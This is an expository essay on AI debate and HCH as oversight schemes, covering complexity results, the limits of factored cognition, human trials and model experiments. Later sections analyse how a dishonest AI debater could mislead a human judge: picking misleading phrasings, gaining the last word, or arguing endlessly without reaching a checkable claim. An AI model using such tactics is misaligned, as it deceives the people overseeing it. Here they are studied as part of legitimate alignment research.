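The single-prover proof turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. These formulas agree with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, and the verifier uses those values to catch lies.

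Suppose the question is how many of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. The answer is three, but the prover claims four. The two parties calculate modulo 101, so there are 101 possible numbers:

1. The verifier asks for the total over y = 0 and y = 1, as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3.
2. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends a false formula, such as 2x + 1.
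3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11.
4. The verifier puts x = 5 into x + y − xy and adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1. She gets 5 + 1 = 6, so the prover lied.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false formula goes undetected with probability at most 1/101. For longer formulas, the parties repeat this for each variable, and the verifier evaluates the whole formula only once, with random numbers in place of the variables. Covering all of PSPACE requires another trick to keep the powers of the variables low.

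Suppose part of the formula is a human judgment, such as whether a traveler would enjoy a trip. Let x be 1 if her passport arrives in time and y be 1 if she travels in February. She can consider all four combinations, but she can't say whether she would enjoy the trip if x were 5. We can rewrite "and" and "or" as algebra because we know exactly how they work, but we don't know this about the traveler, so in the proof she is an oracle, a black box that nobody can rewrite as algebra. Even if she gave some answer for x = 5, the method would fail unless all her answers fitted one simple polynomial.

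A result relativizes if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because single-prover proofs almost surely fall short of PSPACE when the oracle gives a fixed random answer to each question. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Irving works, argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this claim. The claim is a rule of thumb for cases where a human does the checking, and a verifier whose workings everyone knows could use stronger methods.

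Debate passes the test. When an algorithm sometimes consults the traveler, Alice and Bob halve its run as before, until they have narrowed their disagreement to one step. If that step is the traveler's reply to a question, the judge asks her that question. Nobody has to look inside her or ask her anything strange. The proof requires only that the questions be short enough for the judge to ask.

The older NEXP theorem, with two cooperating provers, also relies on algebra. The verifier questions the provers separately to hold them to a single solution. Random checks of that solution alone would be almost useless, since a false solution might violate just one of 2<sup>100</sup> clauses. An algebraic encoding spreads any mistake across the whole solution, so a few random checks will probably find it. The encoding fails with an oracle for the same reason as before.

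Competition replaces the encoding, because Bob knows which clause Alice's solution violates and wants to name it. Alice's copies answer without knowing which clause he named, so cross-examination replaces the separate rooms.

| Class | Provers needed if the verifier's workings are known | Provers needed if the verifier consults an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two who compete |
| NEXP | Two who cooperate but can't communicate | Two who compete, with cross-examination |
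| Problems whose "yes" answers a program can confirm in finite time | Two who cooperate and share entangled quantum particles | Two who compete, with pointers into a table of any size |

The recursion behind HCH also relativizes. When the imitated machine consults the oracle, the copy responsible for that step consults it too. In the EXP proof, the oracle's reply may depend on every cell that holds the query, so a copy has to ask about all of those cells instead of three. The number of cells is still polynomial if the queries are short. The upper bounds also still hold, because a program that simulates the people in the tree can consult the oracle whenever they would.

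The two simulations from 2018, of an HCH tree by a debate and of a debate by an HCH tree, need only a person's replies to ordinary questions, so they also work when the human is a black box. Relativization gives a reason to prefer either debate or HCH to a proof from a single untrusted model, but no reason to choose between debate and HCH.

### What a single model can still prove

Chen and colleagues wanted to do without the second debater. They argue that debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. On a yes-or-no question, the rules give one debater the true side but can't guarantee that this debater is able to win.

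A fully general replacement is impossible. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no short proof system can handle every computation that consults a random oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier can interact, and even if the system only has to stop cheaters with limited computing power. To see why, suppose a person would approve or reject each of a million documents, and we want to know whether the number of approvals is odd. One false reply reverses the answer, so a verifier who checks 500 documents learns almost nothing about whether the answer is right. In a debate, Alice lists all million replies, Bob points to a false one, and the person reads only that document.

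Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation or the oracle. Their first restriction is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's replies are wrong, including any effect of those replies on later questions. One of their protocols works roughly like this:

1. The model lists every question that the computation puts to the human, along with her supposed replies. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which stops it from changing the list later.
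2. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed replies are right. This part involves no oracle, so standard cryptographic methods work.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, the model reveals them, and the human answers those questions herself.

With ε at 1%, a list with more than 1% false replies passes 500 checks with probability below 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. If fewer replies are false, robustness means they don't affect the result. The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the list. This version stops only cheaters with limited computing power. Another version stops all cheaters, but it needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier replies.

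The second restriction is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which makes the algebra work again and reduces the number of oracle questions to one. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since anyone with the whole database can encode it as such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do that with a person.

So for human judgment the protocol depends on robustness. Chen and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote. But according to AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, most real computations have at least one step where an error can ruin the result, such as specifying what the problem means. The agenda makes this point about a newer debate protocol with a similar stability requirement.

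Redundancy can protect such a step. In a computation with a million other questions and a 1% tolerance, about 20,500 rephrasings of the crucial question would be enough, because a cheating model would have to falsify more than half of them, which would exceed the tolerance. But the designers would have to know in advance which question was crucial, and the AISI agenda calls that kind of knowledge unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Redundancy also doesn't help when every question is crucial, as with the million documents.

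This bears on HCH because a fixed HCH tree is a computation that consults a human at every node. If the tree's conclusion were robust, a single model could prove it without an opponent. The conclusion of the town bridge tree isn't robust, because one false reply about the inspection report changes the advice. Checking 500 of the 1,111,111 people at random would find that reply about once in 2,200 attempts.

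### How much the judge has to read

In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The debate can be any length. Their main theorem is that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The first half of the proof uses the method described earlier, in which Alice writes out the judge's procedure and Bob points to a bad step.

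The second half shows by a counting argument that such a judge can't go beyond PSPACE/poly. Suppose she reads ℓ bits one at a time and chooses each position after seeing the earlier bits. There are fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> positions she could ever read. If ℓ is a·log<sub>2</sub> n for some constant a, that is fewer than n<sup>a</sup>, a polynomial number. The debaters can skip every round she could never look at, which leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Her rule for choosing positions fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint that "/poly" allows.

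By the same count, if every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, the judge needs at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits, because she must be able to reach all n bits of the question. A judge who checks at random and may err a third of the time still needs at least log<sub>2</sub> n − 3 bits.

For a question of a million bits, the minimum is 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 bits are enough however complex the problem is. This is somewhat optimistic, because their upper bound is log<sub>2</sub> m + 3, which grows with m, the number of gates in the judge's procedure. Still, a procedure with a trillion gates takes only 43 bits.

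Their method also works on an HCH tree, with people in place of gates. Alice writes down an answer for each of the 1,111,111 people in the bridge tree. If her final answer differs from HCH's, at least one person's listed answer doesn't follow from the subanswers listed below it, because otherwise every listed answer would match HCH's, from the bottom of the tree to the top. Bob points to such a person, which takes 21 bits, and the judge checks the listed answer by doing that person's hour of work, so the verdict is HCH's answer.

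| How to obtain the tree's answer | Hours of human work | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole tree | 1,111,111 | Nothing beyond the people in it |
| One model, 500 random checks | 500 | The conclusion survives errors in 1% of the answers |
| Debate down one path | At most 7 | Bob can tell at each level which subanswer is false |
| Alice lists every answer, Bob points to one | 1 | Bob can find a false step anywhere in the list |

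The last method saves the judge six hours compared with the path, but Alice has to write out the entire tree. If the tree is exponentially large, she can't, so the debaters have to follow a path.

A human judge also has to read more than the logarithmic number of bits. If one "gate" in the judge's procedure is a human judgment, the judge has to read a short pointer plus one full question, and think about that question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would affect the total. They also leave open whether so few bits would be enough if the debaters had limited computing power, because Bob might then not find the false step.

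## From late 2020: who breaks the question down, the humans or the debaters

The methods for obtaining an HCH tree's answer all take the tree as given, but in practice someone has to choose the subquestions. In HCH, the human chooses them before she knows the answer. In debate, Alice chooses them, and an optimal Alice already knows the answer and every way of arguing for it. This difference doesn't matter on a fixed tree, because debate gives HCH's answer there. When the human and Alice each choose their own tree, the difference is the best reason to think that debate's verdict could be closer to the truth.

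### Explaining a proof and finding one

Rafael Harth, who built a formal model of both schemes in late 2020, compares an honest debater to a professor choosing the cleanest way to show that an answer is right, and HCH to a student who is still looking for the answer. On some questions, both would do the same thing. To multiply 987 by 123, for example, both would probably work out 987 × 100, 987 × 20 and 987 × 3, and add the results to get 121,401.

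They would probably differ on whether there are infinitely many primes. Alice can start by claiming that every finite list of primes leaves one out, so there must be infinitely many. If Bob disputes this, she explains that you can find a missing prime by multiplying the listed primes together and adding 1. The result has at least one prime factor, which can't be on the list because dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A judge who can do long division can check whichever step Bob disputes.

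A person who has never seen this proof has no obvious reason to ask whether a list of primes can help her build another prime. She might ask how many primes are below 1,000 and below 1,000,000. Her copies could correctly answer 168 and 78,498, but she would be no closer to a proof.

### Statements, explanations and difficulty

Harth's model consists of a set of statements and a function d that gives each one a difficulty for a particular human. We can choose the scale so that this human can verify a statement if its difficulty is at most 1. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements, including the statement that the rest together imply s. Anyone who disputes s therefore has to dispute something on the list.

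In the idealized debate, Alice states an answer and explains it. Bob points to one statement in the explanation, Alice explains that one, and so on. When Alice chooses to stop, the judge tries to verify the last statement Bob pointed to. Alice wins only if the judge is confident that it is true, so Bob wins if the judge is just 80% sure.

A debate is therefore one path through the space of statements, and the judge only has to deal with the end of it. Call Alice's full plan, with an explanation ready for each statement she is willing to explain further, a debate tree T. Bob picks the path P through T with the hardest ending, so Alice picks the tree whose hardest ending is as easy as possible. She can defend a true answer exactly when

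$$\min_{T}\ \max_{P \text{ in } T}\ d(\text{last statement of } P) \le 1.$$

Harth proved that this condition has a simple description. Let D<sub>0</sub> be the statements the judge can verify directly. Let D<sub>k+1</sub> contain everything in D<sub>k</sub>, plus every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements in D<sub>k</sub>. Alice can defend an answer if and only if it belongs to some D<sub>k</sub>:

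- If the answer is in D<sub>k+1</sub> but not yet in D<sub>k</sub>, she gives the explanation that put it there. Whatever Bob points to is in D<sub>k</sub>, so he runs out of hard statements after at most k + 1 choices.
- If she has a working tree of depth k + 1, each statement in her opening explanation has a working tree of depth k. By induction those statements are in D<sub>k</sub>, which puts the answer in D<sub>k+1</sub>.

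So an optimal honest debater can defend any answer that somebody could, in principle, explain to this judge piece by piece. Much of that explanation may never be needed. If Alice claims that a function with certain properties exists and Bob doesn't dispute it, she never has to construct it, even if the construction takes pages. Harth gives the example of a proof about seven-dimensional spaces in which one step replaces λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1 with (λ + ½)<sup>2</sup> + ¾. If Bob disputes that step, a judge who knows school algebra can settle it without knowing what the proof is about.

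The model assumes that the debaters' words have fixed meanings, so it leaves out the problem cross-examination was meant to solve. The theorem covers only true answers, so it leaves open whether Alice could also defend a false one.

Harth found no matching theorem for HCH. In HCH, the human works out how to break the question down, so a model that abstracts away her thinking has nothing left to describe. HCH can fail on a question that has an easy explanation because nobody in the tree thinks of it. To fix this, Harth imagines giving everyone in the tree a "decomposition oracle", a black box that outputs the best way to break down their question. He thinks that debate, in the limit, is best understood as amplification with such an oracle added.

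### One easy explanation among 10,000

Suppose a true answer has 10,000 possible explanations. One of them consists of three claims that the human can verify, and each of the others contains a claim that is too hard for her. She has time to try 100 explanations, and she has no idea where to start, so she picks them at random. Her chance of finding the easy one is

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%.$$

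An optimal Alice finds it every time.

The gap widens if the three claims are not easy either, and each has one easy explanation among 10,000 of its own. HCH now needs four searches to succeed, one at the top and one for each claim. If each question goes to one person with 100 tries, each search has a 1% chance, so the tree succeeds once in 100 million attempts. In debate, Alice still always wins, and the judge still checks only one statement.

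This is a toy case, and real people don't guess at random. But it shows that debate has a large advantage when good explanations are rare, hard to find and easy to check once found. Many mathematical proofs seem to be like this, though the multiplication above is not.

### Strong and weak factored cognition

"Factored cognition" is the name that Ought gave to this whole approach. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes the idea as splitting the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces, for agents who don't know the big picture. People often speak of a single factored cognition hypothesis on which both debate and amplification depend. In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah split it in two:

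- **Strong:** for any question, a human can either answer it correctly or break it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
- **Weak:** for any question with a correct answer, there exists a tree of subquestions that a human can check. She can verify the answers at the bottom, and she can verify every other answer if she assumes that its subanswers are correct. She also never accepts a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct.

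Under the strong version the human has to find the tree, and under the weak version the tree only has to exist.

| Scheme | Hypothesis it needs | Who has to find the tree |
|---|---|---|
| HCH as a standard for good answers | Strong | The human at each node |
| Iterated amplification | Strong | The human, since the model learns from her breakdowns |
| Debate | Weak | The debaters, who must be capable enough |

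Debate thus requires less of the human and more of the AI. If the debaters can find the tree, the weak hypothesis is enough to make honesty an equilibrium strategy for the debater who goes first. As on a fixed HCH tree, Alice can defend a correct answer against every challenge, down to a claim that the judge verifies, and no strategy can do better than always winning. If both debaters answer at the same time, honesty guarantees each of them at least an even chance of winning, which is the most that either can guarantee in a symmetric game.

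If her answer is wrong, Bob can lead her through wrong subanswers to a claim that the judge rejects. She can avoid reaching that claim only by supporting each claim with another one forever. Without a rule against this, dishonesty can be an equilibrium too.

The obvious rule is to limit the debate's length and have Alice lose if she runs out of rounds. An honest Alice then needs a tree that fits within the limit, and Shah thought that presumably not every question has one. Debate would still work for questions with shallow enough trees.

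Demski doubted even the weak hypothesis. There is presumably a fact about what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no argument, however long, could establish it now. Shah replied that the "correct" answer is the one we would want from an AI system if we knew everything it knew, which in this case is that nobody can tell. Under this definition, the Plato case is no longer a counterexample, but the hypothesis is weaker than it sounds because "correct" no longer means true.

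### Whether HCH can search for the tree

Shah noted that the weak hypothesis may imply the strong one, because if a checkable tree exists, the people in HCH could look for it by trying every possible breakdown. Shah thought that whether this search counts depends on how one thinks about computational budgets.

The reply works very well in the example with 10,000 explanations. The person at the top asks 100 copies to try 100 explanations each, with no overlap. One copy is certain to find the easy explanation, and the search takes 101 people. So the 1% figure applies to one person with poor instructions, and HCH as a whole can do much better.

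Searches inside searches take far more checks. To test an explanation, the tree has to search for explanations of each of its claims, and then for explanations of the claims in those. With 10,000 candidates of three claims each, k levels take roughly 30,000<sup>k</sup> checks. Shah pointed out that HCH trees can be enormous. If everyone asks two questions, a tree that extends 99 levels below the top has about 2<sup>100</sup> people, or 10<sup>30</sup>, and perfect training would reach that size in 99 rounds. That is enough people for six levels of this search but not seven.

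The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the length of an explanation. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are something like 2<sup>100</sup> plausible passages of 100 letters. The key step in the proof about primes is about that long. It is to multiply the listed primes and add one, which gives a number whose prime factors are all missing from the list. A tree of 2<sup>100</sup> people searching blindly could just about find this step, but could not also search for a second one. People who know some mathematics would need far fewer tries, but nobody knows how many fewer.

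Searching this way doesn't shrink the complexity class of problems HCH can solve. HCH can search all polynomial-length explanations with only polynomial depth, for the same reason that it can compute the value of a debate. Harth nevertheless excludes brute force from his model because he holds that a breakdown is supposed to make a problem simpler. Shah disagreed. He thought that reasoning spread over a billion people, let alone 10<sup>30</sup>, needn't look anything like one person's reasoning.

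Nobody can run a tree of 10<sup>30</sup> people, so a trained model can match one only if it learns to get the same answers with less computation. The optimal Alice is idealized too, since her search is assumed to take no computation, while a real debater's would. It would be fairer to compare two trained models that both have to be good at finding explanations. Debate rewards Alice directly for finding one that survives Bob's challenges. In amplification, the model learns from answers that humans have assembled with its help, so a clever breakdown enters the training only after a human has thought of it or a search has found it.

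Search also makes the result depend more on the human's judgment. If she wrongly accepts one in 1,000 bad explanations, a search through 10,000 bad explanations will find about ten that she accepts. HCH then needs the same protection against convincing mistakes that Shah's weak hypothesis assumes for debate.

### Why a long chain of thought may not split

Harth also doubted HCH because of how people come up with good questions. Someone who works on a hard problem for years asks herself a question, learns from the answer, and then asks a better one. A person in HCH gets complete answers from her copies, but she can repeat this cycle only as many times as her hour allows.

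In a simple version of his model, each answered question raises her understanding by a fixed proportion c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)<sup>t</sup>. If c is 10%, she understands 2.6 times as much after ten questions as she did at the start. Someone whose c is a thousandth of that, but who works through a million questions, ends up understanding about 10<sup>43</sup> times as much as at the start. That number isn't realistic, but it shows how much depends on the number of questions if understanding compounds.

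She could ask a copy what to ask next. Harth doubted that this helps much, because the best next question depends on everything she has learned, and she would have to write all of it down for the copy. He called this the translation problem, because people in the tree have to put whatever they pass on into text, and the recipient has to interpret it.

HCH can get around the one-hour limit by having a person pass the question and her notes to a fresh copy of herself, who works for an hour and passes them on again. A long enough chain can go through a million cycles. Its success then depends entirely on the notes and on how much of each hour the next person spends reading them.

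### Trials with people

Ought tried something close to such a chain between September and November 2018. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually take some code to solve. Each programmer had ten minutes with the problem, a shared document of notes, and the code so far, then handed over to someone who had seen none of it.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while the organizers estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. One player remembered spending a whole turn reading the ten pages of notes they had been handed. Turns went best when an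 earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

These results fit Harth's worry about translation, but they are weak evidence about HCH. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, the players had little practice, and they worked in a line rather than a tree. The ten-minute turns were also very short. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one of the harder problems would take a relay more than 50 times as long as a single person. He later said he would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

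Ought had also built two prototypes for splitting up cognitive work, Mosaic and Patchwork. In 2019 it used Mosaic for experiments with trees of questions, in which each person saw only their own subquestion. In another experiment, which it described in January 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by spotting implausible steps. This is closer to what a debate judge does, since the argument was already broken down and participants only had to check it. The result slightly supports the weak hypothesis and has no bearing on the strong one.

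### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that we hardly need such experiments, because companies try to split up problems every day and are bad at it. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He was deliberately harsh and said his considered views were kinder, but his examples deserve an answer.

Wentworth gives the example of a business owner, who knows what the business needs, writing a contract with a lawyer, who knows the law. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to get this kind of cooperation right. He also points out that amplification needs nearly every problem to split well, because a single subproblem that people can't break down may be enough to ruin the result.

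An engineer in the discussion explained why design work is hard to split up. On a team of ten, everyone has to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best fix for a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm. In an HCH tree, the question about the laser might go to a copy who has never heard of the algorithm and who could miss the fix even while giving the best possible answer about lasers.

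Shah listed several ways in which HCH differs from a company:

- Its members are copies with the same goal, so there should be less office politics.
- One model plays every member. Its designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee separately.
- It can be vastly larger than any company, which may allow strategies that no company could use.

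Wentworth responded to the first point by asking why simulated humans, or models that imitate humans, would share the organization's goals any more than real employees do. He accepted the second point, and said that if so much depends on it, somebody should test it with people. He didn't accept the third, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Another commenter took up the point about goals. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of large organizations to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. But some coordination problems remain even among people who trust each other completely. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating rules about what was safe. They then switched to charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19, and most of the negotiating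 stopped. They had been honest with each other from the start, but had lacked an easy way to find out how much an activity was worth to someone else.

The objection seems to me much stronger against HCH than against debate, although Wentworth dismissed both. In debate, Alice knows about both the laser and the algorithm, so she can propose changing the algorithm without anyone having to combine pieces from people who each know one part. The judge may only have to check that the new algorithm tolerates the laser's errors. That check still has to make sense on its own, and an engineer might say that such checks rarely do. The contract is harder for debate too, because whether it is good depends largely on what the owner wants, and Alice has to know both that and the law.

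### Trials with models

In most trials with language models, the designers have supplied the breakdown, which leaves open who would otherwise find it. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized the sections, then summarized the summaries until one was left. People could judge each step without reading the book. When OpenAI tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, readers rated about 5% of its summaries as highly as a typical human one. The summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context, as one would expect if the model summarizes each section without knowing what will matter later.

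A fixed breakdown can work even for a very long task, if the task suits it. In November 2025, a team led by Elliot Meyerson at Cognizant had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, with 20 disks. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handled one move and was given only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. The system chose each move by a vote among repeated calls, and it finished without an error. This is good evidence that mistakes needn't accumulate over a million small steps, but it doesn't show that people or models can find a strategy, because the designers had supplied it.

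At the end of 2025, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab at MIT published a design that lets the model choose how to break a question down. Their system stores a long text outside the model. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and can send pieces to further calls of a language model. This is similar to strong HCH, where people pass on pointers to text they haven't read. On a test that asked for all pairs of entries in a long list that met some condition, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% on its own and 58% with this system. Much of the improvement remained when the model could write code but couldn't call other models, so only part of it came from handing out subquestions. The model had no opponent, and the researchers could grade it against known answers, which a person supervising it on a new question would not have.

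## From late 2020: when the judge can be misled

An optimal Alice can find the one easy explanation among 10,000. If her answer is false, the same skill lets her find the one way of putting it that the judge will accept. Nobody in HCH is trying to mislead anyone, so its members run into the human's blind spots only by accident. Debate's verdict could therefore be further from the truth than HCH's answer, unless Bob can counter Alice's misleading argument.

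### One misleading phrasing in 100

Suppose that a person wrongly accepts a false claim in 1% of the phrasings someone could give it, and that chance decides which phrasings these are. In HCH, she and her copies phrase everything themselves without knowing which phrasings are dangerous, so they go wrong on about 1% of steps. In debate, a dishonest Alice with 100 phrasings to choose from can use a misleading one if there is one, and the chance that there is at least one is

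$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If each phrasing has an independent 1% chance of misleading the judge, a debater who can choose among 500 phrasings has a 99.3% chance of having at least one that works. On a fixed HCH tree, debate gives HCH's answer only if the human reaches the same verdict at each node in both schemes. A debater's choice of phrasing can break that condition, even when the judge is the same person with the same 1% weakness.

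Now suppose Bob can reply, and each of his 100 possible replies has a 1% chance of correcting the misled judge. Alice knows which replies would work, so she needs a phrasing that misleads the judge and that none of Bob's replies can correct. A given phrasing does both with probability 0.01 × 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37%, and at least one of her 100 phrasings does so with probability 31%. Bob's reply has halved her chance of winning. If she can then try 100 ways of undoing his correction, her chance rises to 50%.

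The result is very different if the truth has an advantage, so that each of Bob's replies has a 10% chance of working:

| Statements in the debate | Last speaker | Alice's chance if 1% of Bob's replies work | Alice's chance if 10% of Bob's replies work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | Bob | 31% | 0.003% |
| 3 | Alice | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | Bob | 39% | 0.003% |
| 5 | Alice | 46% | 0.003% |

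When lies and corrections are equally easy, longer debates settle at an error rate of about 43%, far worse than HCH's 1%. When a correction is ten times as likely to work as a lie, debate is far better than HCH. A moderate advantage for the truth in each statement becomes overwhelming when both sides can choose among 100 possible statements. The same is true of an advantage for lies. If 10% of Alice's phrasings mislead and only 1% of Bob's replies work, she wins a two-statement debate 98% of the time. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim.

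The calculation treats each statement as an independent draw, but a judge's weakness can affect many statements at once. For example, a judge who trusts technical language will trust it in every sentence. Bob's corrections also help only if the judge can still take them in. One reader of the 2018 paper compared the worst case to a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a message take control of the program reading it. If Alice's words could take control of a human judge in this way, nothing Bob said afterward would help.

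### Demski's case for debate without HCH

People often defend debate by arguing that it approximates HCH and that HCH sets the standard for a good answer. Demski had doubts about both claims, and in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* he looked for a defense of debate that didn't rely on either.

Demski started from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that if an outcome would be terrible by a person's own values, there is a way to explain to her why. He calls such an explanation a defeater. A human with a reliable supply of defeaters could safely choose among an AI system's plans, because she would hear what was wrong with the bad ones.

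Training a model to produce objections isn't enough to get that supply, because the model would also learn to argue convincingly against good plans. Demski therefore assumes that bad objections have defeaters too, as do bad objections to objections, and so on. He doesn't claim this is clearly true, but he argues that it is hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain the problem with it.

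Demski's argument needs less than factored cognition does. It requires that someone can point out each mistake, but not that anyone build a tree of subquestions that establishes the right answer.

It also changes the purpose of later rounds. In the 2018 analysis, a judge can check any solution that fits in Alice's opening statement, which gives NP, and further rounds raise debate toward PSPACE. Demski imagines a judge who is choosing a route through many cities and approves any route the AI describes as "peaceful" or "democratic", without adding up the distances. With one statement, debate doesn't even give NP for this judge, because the best opening is the one that triggers her blind spot. If Bob can then get her to add up the distances, the second round only restores what the first was supposed to provide. Demski suggested that debate's extra power might be "eaten up by error correction",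 though he left open that honest debaters could still reach PSPACE.

Shah first replied that one statement would be enough for NP if the judge could say "I don't know". After hearing the route example, he agreed that one statement wouldn't be enough for a judge who is confidently wrong.

Demski also changed the scoring. After each statement, the human judges only that statement, assuming nobody will refute it. A player who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes loses no points, and the game may end at random after any turn.

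In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues hardly eat donuts, and the second concedes. Each player has refuted the other once, so both finish with −1. If the second had conceded immediately, both would have finished with 0.

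The larger penalty is there to make lying unprofitable. Suppose the game ends with probability p after each statement, and an honest opponent refutes every lie if the game continues. If a refutation cost only 1 point, the average value of a lie would be

$$1 - (1-p) = p,$$

which is always better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it is

$$1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is negative whenever p is below one half. If p is 10%, a lie gains 0.1 points under the first rule and loses 0.8 under the second.

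### The last word

Shah pointed out that the same penalty can silence an honest player. If the first player opens with a lie, the second can earn 1 point by refuting it, but then loses 2 if the first has a convincing false comeback. Refuting the lie is worthwhile only if the chance of such a comeback is below 50%. Otherwise the second player concedes and the lie stands. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, conceding means losing, so the second player would at least try to refute the lie. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

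His own worry was that a losing player in a zero-sum debate has no reason to stop. If every statement has some convincing reply, the players can argue indefinitely, and whoever speaks last wins. Shah thought this changed less than it seemed to. A dishonest debater would keep arguing, but that alone wouldn't make honesty a losing strategy. If false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest side has the last word whatever the order of speaking, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If they never run out, no scoring rule can help, because the players see only that every statement has a convincing reply and can't tell from that which strategy is honest.

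Demski conceded that non-zero-sum scoring helps only under strange assumptions, and that debate looks doomed under those assumptions anyway. Shah gave up his claim that Demski's assumptions imply weak factored cognition, the hypothesis that a checkable tree exists for every question with a correct answer.

Demski then fell back on a claim about training. Even if a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to anything, he argued, false replies might be much harder to find than honest ones. A model trained against strong honest debaters might never learn to lie, because its first clumsy lies would all fail. He admitted that it would be hard to be confident of this, and the discussion left him trusting debate somewhat less.

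The phrasing calculation supports his retreat from a claim about equilibrium. With 100 options per turn and a tenfold advantage for corrections, the truth nearly always wins. With 1,000 options, the last speaker wins more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not corrections have an advantage, because even if each reply has only a 1% chance of working, at least one almost certainly will. So if the judge has enough blind spots, debaters of limited skill could give better answers than optimal debaters. This is awkward for debate's verdict as an ideal, since that verdict assumes optimal play.

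### Arguments that never reach the ground

A dishonest debater can also avoid refutation by never making a claim that the judge can check. Demski gave an example in which one player correctly says that 2 + 2 is 4 and splits the sum into simpler ones. The other says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the judge asks about 2 + 3, the dishonest player says that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on forever. If asked which step of the honest argument is wrong, the dishonest player says that it would take too long to find. Requiring each player to object to a specific claim would prevent this, as would following both arguments in parallel. Shah noted that the second remedy only doubles the work.

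Circular arguments cause a similar problem, and HCH is more exposed to them. Suppose the person at the top wants to know 100 + 100 and asks a copy for 2 × 100. That copy turns the question back into 100 + 100 and asks another copy, who has reached the depth limit and guesses 150. The guess goes back up as the final answer. A deeper tree only repeats the circle more times. Nobody notices the circle, because each person sees one question and doesn't know who asked it or why.

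In debate, Bob has seen the whole argument, so he can tell the judge that Alice is using 100 + 100 to support a claim about 100 + 100. This works for short circles, but the judge may not be able to follow a long one. Requiring every subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from prevents circles in HCH, and is one of the remedies for the gap in the original definition. The link between debate and a fixed HCH tree needs the same condition. If Alice argues in circles, she isn't following any finite tree, so the proof that her answer must match HCH's doesn't apply.

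### Errors and optimization inside HCH

An error on 1% of steps can also make HCH wrong far more than 1% of the time. If one false reply changes the final answer, a tree of 111 people, with ten subquestions each and two levels below the top, is right 33% of the time. With one more level, it has 1,111 people and is right about once in 70,000 attempts. Debate on the same tree would do no better if the judge made the same mistakes, because Bob could steer an honest Alice to a step the judge gets wrong.

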